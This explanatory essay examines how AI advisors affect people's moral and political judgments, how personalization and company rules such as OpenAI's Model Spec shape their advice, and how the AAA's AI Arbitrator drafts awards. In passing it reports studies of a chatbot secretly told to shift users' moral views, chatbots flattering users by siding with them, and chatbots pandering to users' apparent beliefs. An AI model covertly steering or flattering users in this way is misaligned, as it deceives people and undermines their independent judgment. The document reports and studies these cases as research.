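An advisor that always agrees may also stop people from changing their minds. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3 percent of the time when it agreed. This task didn't involve moral judgment, but people who ask an AI that always agrees with them about a deposit would likewise have little reason to reconsider.

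### Following the advice without the reasons

Advisors can also persuade people to change their minds. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave British participants everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a slider from −50 for the selfish choice to 50 for the generous one.

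In a study of 189 people, those who read selfish advice ended up about 13 points nearer the selfish end of the scale than those who read generous advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some readers that a philosopher had written it. Readers considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but the advice had no more effect when it was attributed to him.

Another 490 people judged a dilemma before and after advice from a chatbot that had earlier been either helpful or absurd. The absurd one had told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. By the paper's estimates, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish choice, whichever chatbot gave it. Generous advice moved them less, by about 6 points from the helpful chatbot and 11 from the absurd one, and the difference between those two could be chance.

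The third study gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when sold at a low price. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selling online, and the ridiculous reasons moved them about 7 points back towards the uncle. The averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people about 10 points. This was not significantly more than advice without reasons, but a larger study might find that good reasons help a little.

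Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. This is a problem for a common standard because people have to apply it to cases nobody has ruled on. Someone who has learned only that selling online is fine can't explain the decision to the uncle or apply the same principle to a garage deposit.

People's moral judgments moved in whichever direction the researchers had told the model to argue. This deference would therefore bring a population's judgments closer together if all its advisors gave similar advice, and split them if advisors gave different advice to different communities.

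### How long the changes last

Advice that people forget within an hour won't change norms, so Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, questioned people again after two weeks. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does the job badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They discussed four of the scenes with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot had secret instructions to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. After rating each of the other four scenes, participants chatted about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs.

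High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the chat and to 6.8 two weeks later, when 47 people answered again. Low ratings, which only 26 of those people had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings of the other four scenes barely changed.

Both changes were towards the middle of the scale, which makes them hard to interpret. People who give an extreme rating one day tend to give a milder one later even without persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. To check for this, Teng and colleagues separated the high and low ratings of the scenes that people had not discussed. These ratings had not changed straight after the chat, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks the high ones fell too, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The difference between the two therefore shrank, and some of the apparently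 lasting change would probably have happened anyway. The study is too small to support its claim that the effect grew stronger.

The study also compared conversations about a scene with conversations about pets. Any five-minute discussion of the scene might have moderated extreme ratings, regardless of the chatbot's purpose.

The chatbot had a weaker effect on how much punishment people wanted. Overall, they moved slightly toward its position right after the chat, but not two weeks later. So even if a chatbot made Marta think worse of late deliveries, she might be no more willing to stop ordering, and the wholesaler would have no added reason to fear losing her business.

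Evidence of lasting change is better for beliefs about facts. Landes and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent. Two months later the reduction had not changed significantly. This suggests that AI conversation can bring people with unusual beliefs closer to everyone else, at least on questions of fact. But the experiment measured how strongly people believed a theory, not how far apart political groups are.

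### Moving everyone the same way

Research on political opinion offers clearer evidence that AI can push many people in one direction. In Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read GPT-4o summaries, and both were factually accurate. The researchers then asked them about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

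The Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and the GPT-4o readers 3.57 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The difference is small, 0.14 standard deviations, but nobody had asked GPT-4o for a liberal slant. It was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, so the study doesn't show that every group moved. When the researchers did ask for a liberal slant, all three groups moved by about 0.2 points. A uniform shift like that would make a country slightly more liberal without changing how divided it is.

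Researchers at Cornell University found a similar effect from autocomplete, which suggests text as people type. They asked people about issues such as the death penalty while an AI system offered suggestions slanted to one side. The study had 2,582 participants, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. People who saw the slanted suggestions moved towards the AI's position, including some who never used the suggested text, as Scientific American reported. Warning people about the bias did not prevent this shift.

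People's views are probably easiest to change on subjects they have hardly thought about. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment that used obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, for that reason. Participants who talked to a politically slanted chatbot tended to move towards its side. The same chatbot might have less effect on views about family duty or debt, which are usually firmer.

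### When groups react differently

The clearest sign of groups moving apart also comes from Shu and colleagues. When they told GPT-4o to write summaries with a conservative slant, conservative readers moved about 0.17 points to the right, while moderates and liberals did not move detectably. The same text would widen the gap between conservatives and liberals. This effect depended on deliberate instructions, though, and the researchers measured opinions right after people read the summaries.

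Distrust of an advisor could also keep groups apart. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. The researchers first warned some of them that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources, and this warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. If Yusuf thought an advisor was on Daniel's side, he might discount even good advice from it about deposits.

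This seems to conflict with the finding by Landes and colleagues that participants followed advice from a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance. People may be more willing to follow a foolish advisor than a partisan one, though the two experiments also covered different kinds of questions.

Religious communities are an obvious place to look for such differences, since many already have tribunals. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports two surveys of 695 Americans in 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked AI for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics.

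Most of the link between being religious and asking AI for advice seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice. Religious people also consulted more of the 13 other, nonreligious sources in the surveys. The link was stronger among people who found those other sources easy to reach, so loneliness is an unlikely explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a deposit and then asks a brother and a friend may hear an objection that the chatbot left out.

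The surveys can't show whether AI changed anyone's beliefs. They also provide little evidence about Daniel's or Yusuf's communities, because each survey included only four Jews and four Muslims.

### Years of use, and whole communities

Even a small effect could matter if it built up over years. Suppose each week's reading moved someone 0.1 points to the left on the five-point scale. If nothing faded, the most conservative reader would become extremely liberal in 40 weeks, which is absurd. If half the accumulated change faded before the next week's reading, the total would never exceed 0.2 points. The real figure could be anywhere in between, and an experiment that ends after one session can't narrow it down.

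In the experiments, researchers also chose each person's advisor. Outside experiments, people choose their own, and Cheng and colleagues found that they prefer one that agrees with them. Over several years, Daniel might try three advisors and keep the one that agrees with his reading of rental agreements. He might also get bored with it, or notice that it never disagrees.

Most importantly, these studies measured individual opinions, while a norm depends on what people expect of each other. Yusuf could change his mind about deposits and still know what his neighbours would say. To test for fragmentation, researchers could give personalized advisors to some congregations for a year and a single shared advisor to others. They could then ask members to predict how the rest of their congregation would judge a deposit dispute, and compare the predictions with the actual judgments.

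## Are AI advisors becoming more alike or more different?

If personalized advisors all gave the same advice, giving them to one congregation and a shared advisor to another would make little difference. Whether Daniel and Yusuf get different answers about the oil depends on how companies build the advisors and on which ones the two men choose.

### A few products and a pull towards the middle

A few products supply much of the world's AI advice. Kotran (2026) reports in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and Google's Gemini more than a billion monthly users. In a Pew survey that Kotran cites, 42 percent of American adults used chatbots to search for information.

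Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, describes how a few television networks gave most Americans much the same news in the 1950s and 1960s. Cable broke up that audience. The number of national cable networks rose from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998, and viewers could pick channels that suited their politics. Mihm, a historian, expects chatbots to restore some of the old consensus because a language model produces the most likely answer given its training data, which is usually the conventional one. He also expects some groupthink.

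The legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry has studied how AI models respond to questions with many good answers. According to Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025), ChatGPT's list of important nineteenth-century people included Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria, and its list of the best television series was mostly British and American hits. Models learn mainly from English text and favour whatever appears in it most often.

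A setting called temperature makes this narrowing stronger or weaker. Suppose a model gives Lincoln a probability of 0.7, Darwin 0.2 and Simón Bolívar 0.1. If each name were a single choice, then at temperature T the chance of an answer with probability p would be

p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the answers).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it answers Lincoln 91 percent of the time and Bolívar about 2 percent. At 2, it answers Lincoln 52 percent of the time and Bolívar 20 percent. Shur-Ofry also warns that today's AI output becomes training text for later models. A second model trained only on answers produced at 0.5, and also run at 0.5, would choose Lincoln 99 percent of the time. Real training data still include plenty of human writing, so the effect would be slower.

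Shur-Ofry wants regulators to adopt a principle of "multiplicity", under which AI systems would show people that other answers exist. Companies could let users raise the temperature easily, or add a notice that other answers are possible. Governments could also encourage a variety of AI systems, so that people could get a second opinion. For moral questions, the notice seems much better than a higher temperature, which would give Daniel and Yusuf different answers at random, and neither would know what the other had read. A notice that landlords and tenants often disagree about oil stains would help each man predict the other's view.

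### Do chatbots moderate everyone?

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tested whether popular chatbots pull people together. His article, excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, contrasts media that amplify radical voices, such as TikTok and the printing press, with radio and television, which favoured elites and experts. He had each chatbot discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. According to the news site Hvylya, half of the simulated users had no stated politics and half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. He matched personas to chatbots using polling on which chatbots partisans prefer.

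All the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. In a passage in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch calls chatbots "depolarising and technocratising", meaning they also favour expert opinion. The moderating effect held even when the chatbots knew the user's politics, so flattery did not cancel it out.

Elon Musk's Grok, however, nudged users to the right, while OpenAI's GPT nudged them to the left. Suppose political views run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, with GPT at −2 and Grok at 2, and each conversation moves a person a fifth of the way towards the chatbot. A user at −9 who chooses GPT would move to −7.6, and a user at 9 who chooses Grok would move to 7.6, so the gap between them would shrink from 18 points to 15.2. But if a moderate at −1 chose GPT and a moderate at 1 chose Grok, they would move to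 −1.2 and 1.2, slightly further apart. Chatbots could therefore make extreme users more moderate while sorting everyone else into two camps.

UnHerd (2026) called Burn-Murdoch's analysis "at best, questionable". Its main weakness is probably that it used simulated users. A simulated partisan may change its position more easily than a person who has argued about gun control for thirty years. The topics were also political, and people may have firmer views on rent and family duty than on many policies, or belong to communities that support those views more strongly. The test is still useful evidence about the chatbots, since it compared several of them on the same questions.

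Models can also share a bias and still give people different answers. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70 percent of the time when it already existed, but about 34 percent of the time when the same trade-off was presented as new. If Daniel mentions that landlords in his building have always kept the deposit for oil stains, and Yusuf mentions that landlords on his old street never did, this bias would favour a different custom for each of them. Similarly, a model that flatters users by siding with them gives two people in a quarrel opposite advice. The chatbots showed no clear status quo bias in their advice on recipes and home heating, so the bias may be limited to certain subjects.

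### Company rules as common defaults

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not cover. The new version therefore groups its guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects.

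The rule that matters most for Daniel and Yusuf is that models should approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users can ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not infer that they want one from what they would probably like to hear. Daniel should get an answer based on Jewish law if he asks how a rabbi would rule on the deposit, but his religion should not affect the answer if he only asks who is right.

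OpenAI does not want to settle moral questions for its users. It argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Models instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers work within them, and users direct the model within whatever room is left. But a default still has a large effect when a billion people use it and few change it, and someone has to decide what counts as an objective answer about, for example, an oil stain.

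Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its model Claude, emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the contrast, partly because OpenAI removed passages about loving humanity and being curious. Two models built on these foundations may still agree that Daniel should return most of the $800, just as a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree that it is wrong to lie to a widow about her pension.

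These documents do not settle hard cases either. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. The Model Spec could still influence products beyond OpenAI's own, because anyone may copy it, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) recommends it as a template even to teams that use other companies' models.

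### How a model adapts to one person

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, explain personalization by starting from how a language model writes. It works out how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. A personalized model also takes the user into account, so the probability of the next word becomes

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ),

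where wₜ is the next word and Uᵢ stands for what the system has about user i. After the words "Daniel should", for example, the chance of "return" might be 0.6 for a stranger, 0.45 for Daniel and 0.7 for Yusuf.

The simplest way to add Uᵢ is to put text about the user before the conversation. Users write this text themselves in custom instructions, while memory adds notes from earlier conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* gives the example of a user who turns down Meta AI's omelette suggestion because they are vegan, which Meta AI can then take into account when suggesting recipes. By mid-2025 ChatGPT was also drawing on users' recent conversations. A system can also look up a user's files or emails (retrieval).

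Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new material, such as one person's ratings of its replies. It costs more, and ordinary users rarely need it now that models can read very long texts, including a whole user profile, along with a question.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish the explicit signals a system learns from, such as instructions and ratings, from implicit ones, such as how a person phrases a question. Relying on implicit signals is more likely to lead to profiling, where the system treats Yusuf as a typical Muslim because of his name. Relying on explicit ratings is more likely to reinforce the user's existing biases. Swaminathan and Danks add that a system's picture of someone's values is nearly always partial and noisy, and may be smoother than their actual values. Personalized advisors may therefore differ from each other less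 than their users do.

The October Model Spec limits how models may use this information. According to KIberblick, a model should not use information just because it has it, should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If Yusuf once asks for an answer based on Islamic law, the model should not answer all his later questions that way. If he asks how his history affected an answer, the model should tell him accurately.

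Even a model that followed these rules perfectly could give the two men different advice, because memory supplies facts as well as values. Daniel's advisor has read his rental agreement, which says the floor must be clean, and Yusuf's has years of conversations about how motorcycles leak, so the two could apply the same principle and reach opposite conclusions. This difference is easier to resolve than a difference in values, since each advisor might change its answer if it had the other man's facts.

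*AI Pandering* (2026) warns of a less visible kind of difference. It points out that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, writes each reply in response to the earlier turns of a conversation, so it can adapt its information to the user's apparent beliefs without a stored profile. To measure this for moral advice, researchers could give a model the same deposit dispute with Daniel's history, with Yusuf's and with none, then repeat the test with several companies' models. If the user's history changed the answers more than the choice of company did, personalization would be the stronger force.

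### Advisors built for a creed or a side

People can also choose an advisor that already shares their outlook. Kirk and colleagues distinguish this from personalization because the model need not adapt to the user. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) mentions Father Justin, a Catholic chatbot that offers advice on faith and debates theology. A secular example is DigiDan, a model fine-tuned on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers, including some Dennett scholars, could not reliably tell its answers from his.

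Such a chatbot has one fixed outlook, and Lang doubts that anyone would choose it without already sharing at least part of that outlook. Its users will therefore be mostly people who already belong, which limits its power to convert anyone. But it is more likely than a personalized advisor to harden a community's separate rules, because hundreds of people at Yusuf's mosque could get the same answer about deposits from one Islamic chatbot and expect each other to know it. If many English sharia councils used the same chatbot, they could even disagree with one another less, but their answers would be no closer to a beth din's.

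Communities can build these advisors themselves by retraining open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer's rules no longer apply to a model once somebody retrains it. Kirk and colleagues cite GPT-4chan, which was trained to write like users of an anonymous internet forum and produced extremely toxic text. A congregation could use the same technique with better intentions.

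But retraining leaves much of the original model in place. DigiDan's creators described its answers as a compromise between GPT-3's defaults and the new material. A chatbot retrained on a community's religious texts would probably give distinctive answers about marriage and interest on loans, which those texts discuss at length, and fairly ordinary ones about removing oil stains. Some open models were also trained to imitate stronger ones and may have picked up their tendencies. Creed-based chatbots have far fewer users than ChatGPT and Gemini. Partisans' preferences among the big chatbots probably matter more for now because they involve millions of people.

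### Whose values, and from when?

A personalized advisor has to work from some version of its user's values, but those values can change. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor", keeping to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon", adopting whatever values the user holds now.

Lang imagines an advisor that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to be, and gives advice that should narrow the gap. A user who wants to be a vegetarian but has lapsed asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advisor reminds them of their goal, and the user replies that they don't hold that value. There are three possible explanations:

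1. The advisor's model was wrong, and the user never cared about vegetarianism.
2. The user has changed their mind.
3. The user still believes in it but is giving in to temptation and making excuses.

A user who says "I never believed that" is claiming that the advisor misjudged their values, while one who says "I no longer believe that" is claiming that their values changed. Either statement could also be an excuse. An advisor that never updated its view of a user's values would hold people to values they have honestly given up, but one that updated whenever a user acted differently would approve every lapse.

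Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and user discuss the apparent change and each gives reasons. The advisor could ask what the user was feeling, whether earlier commitments had also seemed too demanding, and what is different this time. A sudden, large and poorly explained change would need more justification than a small one, but the user would still decide. OpenAI's revised Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, takes a similar position. A model can point out that someone might later regret an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of what the person will decide "as a decision the user has already made".

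Co-reasoning seems sensible for an individual, though it takes a lot of effort for people who only want a quick answer. It is less clearly good for a group. If members of Yusuf's mosque gradually came to accept ordinary bank loans, advisors that kept to each member's original views could give opposite advice about the same loan to a man who signed up in 2024 and one who signed up in 2030. Advisors that updated with their users' views would follow the change as it spread. Neither kind would tell a member what the mosque as a whole now expects, which he needs to know if he cares about his standing there.

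Critics could call such an advisor solipsistic because it only reflects people's own opinions back to them. Lang replies that many users would want to be better parents or neighbours, and that good advice would send them to talk to their families and neighbours. Lang admits that this depends on the user's goals. Someone who wants radical self-reliance might become more isolated. Lang also argues that many separate advisors are safer than a single central one that nudges everybody. This advantage is a reason not to treat sameness as the goal.

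However, Lang argues that an advisor cannot let users choose its theory of how values change, because accepting a revision to that theory would undermine the method the advisor used to accept it. Even fully personalized advisors from one company would therefore share a view of what counts as honestly changing one's mind.

### Limits that one answer at a time cannot enforce

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of limits on personalization, in which no lower level can override a higher one. The law bans some outputs for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own policy, so one might let users build a model with far-left or far-right values while another might allow only centrist ones. Users control everything else, such as reading level and style.

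This works well against individual outputs that are harmful in themselves, but it does much less about polarization, which Kirk and colleagues also list as a risk. No reply that Daniel or Yusuf receives about a garage floor would break a law or a reasonable company policy. If their communities drifted apart, the cause would be millions of such replies, each harmless. To notice, a company would have to compare the answers it gives to different groups, and the three levels do not require that.

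For now, the pressures making AI advisors more alike look stronger than those making them more different. Most users rely on a few products, the main chatbots moderate extreme views, and OpenAI's rules discourage its models from guessing which perspective a person wants. The evidence is better for politics than for everyday morality, and better for what chatbots write than for what people come to believe.

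Commercial pressure could weaken this. Kotran expects chatbots to stay accurate because their makers' most important customers are businesses that need reliable answers, such as law firms and banks. But companies also want ordinary users to come back, and people prefer advisors that agree with them. A company that earned most of its money from personal subscriptions might let its models infer a perspective.

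A reversal would not require a change in company policy, though, because the Model Spec already allows users and developers to ask explicitly for a perspective. If a mosque and a synagogue each sent their members custom instructions to paste into their chatbots, within a week thousands of people could start getting their own community's answers to questions about deposits.

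## How far has AI adjudication come, and what limits it?

If Yusuf's chatbot, using instructions from his mosque, told him that Daniel owed him the $800, Daniel could ignore it, but an arbitrator's award is much harder to ignore. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) started offering an "AI Arbitrator" that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to sign. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first time a major arbitration institution had used AI to generate awards. The AAA's competitor JAMS offered AI transcription of hearings and little else in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

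### One case, from claim to signed award

Suppose a contractor pours a concrete floor for Yusuf's workshop and bills him $18,000. The floor cracks, and Yusuf won't pay. Their contract sends disputes to the American Arbitration Association (AAA).

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor files online with a short account of the dispute, the sum claimed and a copy of the contract, and pays $2,500 to cover the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. Yusuf then has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If he refuses, the contractor gets the $2,500 back and the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

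If Yusuf agrees, the contractor has ten business days to send its argument and evidence, he has ten to answer, and the contractor has ten to reply. Nobody testifies. The AI summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities. Both sides can comment on the summaries, so Yusuf can point out if the AI has overlooked his photographs of the cracks.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any connection with either side, and the AAA will find a replacement if Yusuf objects on grounds such as bias. The AI lists the key issues, such as whether the contractor poured the concrete in freezing weather, and the arbitrator edits the list. The AI then analyses each issue, takes the arbitrator's comments and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, change or rewrite the draft, and must normally sign the award within five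 business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, Yusuf can ask only for typing or arithmetic mistakes to be corrected.

Yusuf never sees the AI's analysis or its draft. He and the contractor can check how it read their papers, but only the arbitrator can check its reasoning.

The value of the arbitrator's review depends on how closely they examine the AI's draft. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says the AI makes no decisions on its own, but under the rules both sides "consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision". An arbitrator may find it easier to sign a finished draft than to start again. The share of drafts that arbitrators change would be good evidence of how closely they review them. The law firm Travers Smith thinks parties would want to know in each case whether the arbitrator had confirmed the AI's decision.

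The software also makes more mundane mistakes. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026, one screen sometimes wrongly shows that the claimant filed no position statement. The AAA asks anyone who sees this to contact it so it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything.

### The awards behind the drafts

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 AAA construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). Experts also labelled examples, and construction arbitrators tested the system and gave feedback. In *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, Brauer (2026) asks which awards the AAA used and who won those cases. If contractors won most of them because owners rarely submitted good evidence, the AI might have learned to favour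 contractors.

Landes and Posner argued that arbitrators have little reason to write decisions for others to learn from. The AAA's AI nevertheless applies the reasoning in past awards to new cases, much as a court applies precedent, but Yusuf's lawyer can't read the 1,500 awards. In *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects this method to make outcomes somewhat more predictable and consistent. But they would be predictable mainly to someone who could run the system.

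Since March 2026 outsiders have been able to do something close to that with the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched for construction disputes. It takes one side's documents and produces a non-binding simulated decision. Before refusing to pay, Yusuf could learn that an arbitrator would probably award the contractor $12,000, which might settle the dispute for the price of a simulation.

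But the simulator gets only one side's account. If Yusuf leaves out the email in which he told the contractor to hurry, it may forecast that he will win, while the contractor's simulation forecasts the opposite. Both would then go to arbitration more confident than before, as Daniel and Yusuf were after consulting their personal advisors.

### How much it saves, and how many people use it

The AAA claims on its website that the AI Arbitrator makes cases 20 to 25 percent faster and 35 to 45 percent cheaper. It has also forecast that a case that used to take 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45, a cut of 40 to 50 percent. The two time savings can't both be typical. The smaller one came from early testing, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, and the larger one is a projection.

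If Yusuf and the contractor each used all the time the rules allow, the case would take at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the days for comments on the summaries. That is about as long as an ordinary documents-only case. The AI can draft an award in minutes, so the parties use most of the remaining time.

Quinn Emanuel reported that the AI Arbitrator had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA later opened the service to commercial cases as well as construction ones. In early December 2026, the AAA's web page listed several industry prizes for the AI Arbitrator but not the number of cases it had decided. The page also didn't mention insurance, which Travers Smith had expected to be among the next fields.

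The service takes only claims for money between two parties, and in July 2026 it could not issue binding awards in California. Its rules set no limit on claim size, although lawyers described the early service as being for low-value disputes. The AAA's consumer rules have a separate threshold of $25,000 for deciding cases on documents alone. The AAA considered doubling that threshold in 2025 but decided not to, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *AAA Unveils Significant Revisions to Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025).

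Even if every eligible business used the AI Arbitrator, most of the work of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) would be unaffected. The AAA's *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions* page lists 580,000 cases filed in 2025. Almost 12,000 of them, about 2 percent, were between businesses, according to its *2025 AAA Annual Report*. The AAA expects to eventually extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where companies write the arbitration clauses.

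### Automated systems that already have cases

Online marketplaces have handled disputes with software for far longer. Colin Rule, who directed dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011, helped build a system that eventually handled about 60 million disputes a year, most without human involvement. If a buyer complained that a parcel never arrived, the software asked both sides a few set questions and suggested a remedy, such as a refund. Staff dealt with the remaining cases.

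Most of those disputes ended in a settlement, so the software was closer to a mediator than a judge. It worked largely because eBay could reverse the payment, so nobody had to go to court to collect. Buyers and sellers had also accepted the process when they signed up, so eBay avoided the AAA's problem of getting people already in a dispute to agree on a forum.

Kleros, a service on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018, uses human jurors and automates the rest of the process. Jurors deposit tokens for a chance of selection. If three of them hear a complaint about a badly made website, and two vote for the client and one for the designer, the software pays the two and takes part of the third juror's deposit. Jurors therefore gain by voting as they expect the others to vote, which rewards them for finding a common standard but could also reward them for following a common prejudice.

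Kleros has many specialized courts, each with its own written policy, and its token holders can vote to create more courts. Setting up a new one costs very little. Most disputes Kleros hears come from the blockchain world, but in 2021 a Mexican court enforced an arbitration award in a rent dispute. The human arbitrator had adopted the decision of Kleros jurors, much as AAA arbitrators sign drafts they did not write.

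### Can an AI be an arbitrator?

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 never clearly defines arbitration, so it doesn't settle whether courts must enforce an AI's award. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. On that reading, if two companies agreed to use an AI arbitrator, courts should enforce its decision. But Schmitz also doubts that courts would enforce an award no human had signed. The Supreme Court has described arbitration as a decision by a neutral third party, and it is unclear whether software counts as one.

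The AAA avoids the problem by having a person sign the award. That leaves open how much the person must do, and American courts are badly placed to decide this because they generally can't review an arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that even an invented citation would be enough on its own to overturn an award.

*LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first case to raise the question directly. A customer of the video game company Valve claimed that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his dispute in 2024 and had combined claims without consent. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether his claims were true or whether they mattered. The dispute raised no question of federal law and was worth less than the $75,000 needed to bring such a case to federal court on other grounds.

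The same thing will happen to most small disputes, the kind people are most likely to give to an AI. State courts can still hear a challenge, but the loser has to pay for a lawsuit over a few thousand dollars. Judges may therefore take years to decide how much human review an award needs.

A Canadian court went further in 2026 and set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, as Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported. The decision appears to be the first of its kind. Law360 asks how much reliance is too much, and how anyone could detect it when the award contains no obvious errors such as invented cases. Yusuf would have this difficulty. He would know that an AI had written a draft, because he had agreed to it, but not how long the arbitrator had spent on it.

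A 2026 California bill, SB 574, would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to its official digest on CalMatters. Arbitrators would also have to warn the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case file. The AAA opposed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The AAA has told its users that the AI makes a preliminary decision, so it would find it hard to argue that its arbitrators delegate no part of their decision-making.

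Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of AI laws on September 30, 2026. They included limits on AI in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*, so SB 574 was very probably among them. SB 574 may not survive a challenge. Horton points out that the Supreme Court strikes down state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration, so a flat ban on AI might fail. He thinks a narrower rule, such as one against awards that no human has reviewed, would have a better chance.

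An award enforced abroad faces other objections. Most countries enforce foreign awards under the New York Convention, which covers awards "made by arbitrators". Akin Gump warns that the losing party could argue that an award drafted by AI doesn't qualify, or that enforcing it would violate the country's public policy. A human signature weakens the first argument but doesn't remove it.

In the European Union, the AI Act classes a system as "high-risk" if it helps a court apply the law to the facts or does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. Most of the resulting duties fall on the supplier, which has to use good training data, manage risks and make human oversight possible. The body that uses the system has to carry out that oversight and keep records. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for these uses, according to the National Law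 Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A recital in the Act limits the category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A rabbinical court in Antwerp that issued binding awards drafted by AI would fall under it, but a chatbot that told two members of a congregation what Jewish law recommends probably would not.

### Which disputes become worth deciding

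The AI Arbitrator costs less than an ordinary arbitration, but the size of the saving depends on the human arbitrator's pay. The American Arbitration Association's *Commercial Arbitration Fee Schedule 2025* (2025) lists fees of $950 at the start and $825 later for an ordinary claim under $75,000, not including the arbitrator's pay. In mass arbitration, an arbitrator who decides a case on documents gets $1,500, according to a fee summary on JD Supra. At that rate the ordinary case costs $3,275, and the AI Arbitrator, at $2,500, saves 24 percent. The AAA reports savings of 35 to 45 percent, which would require an arbitrator's fee of about $2,100 to $2,800.

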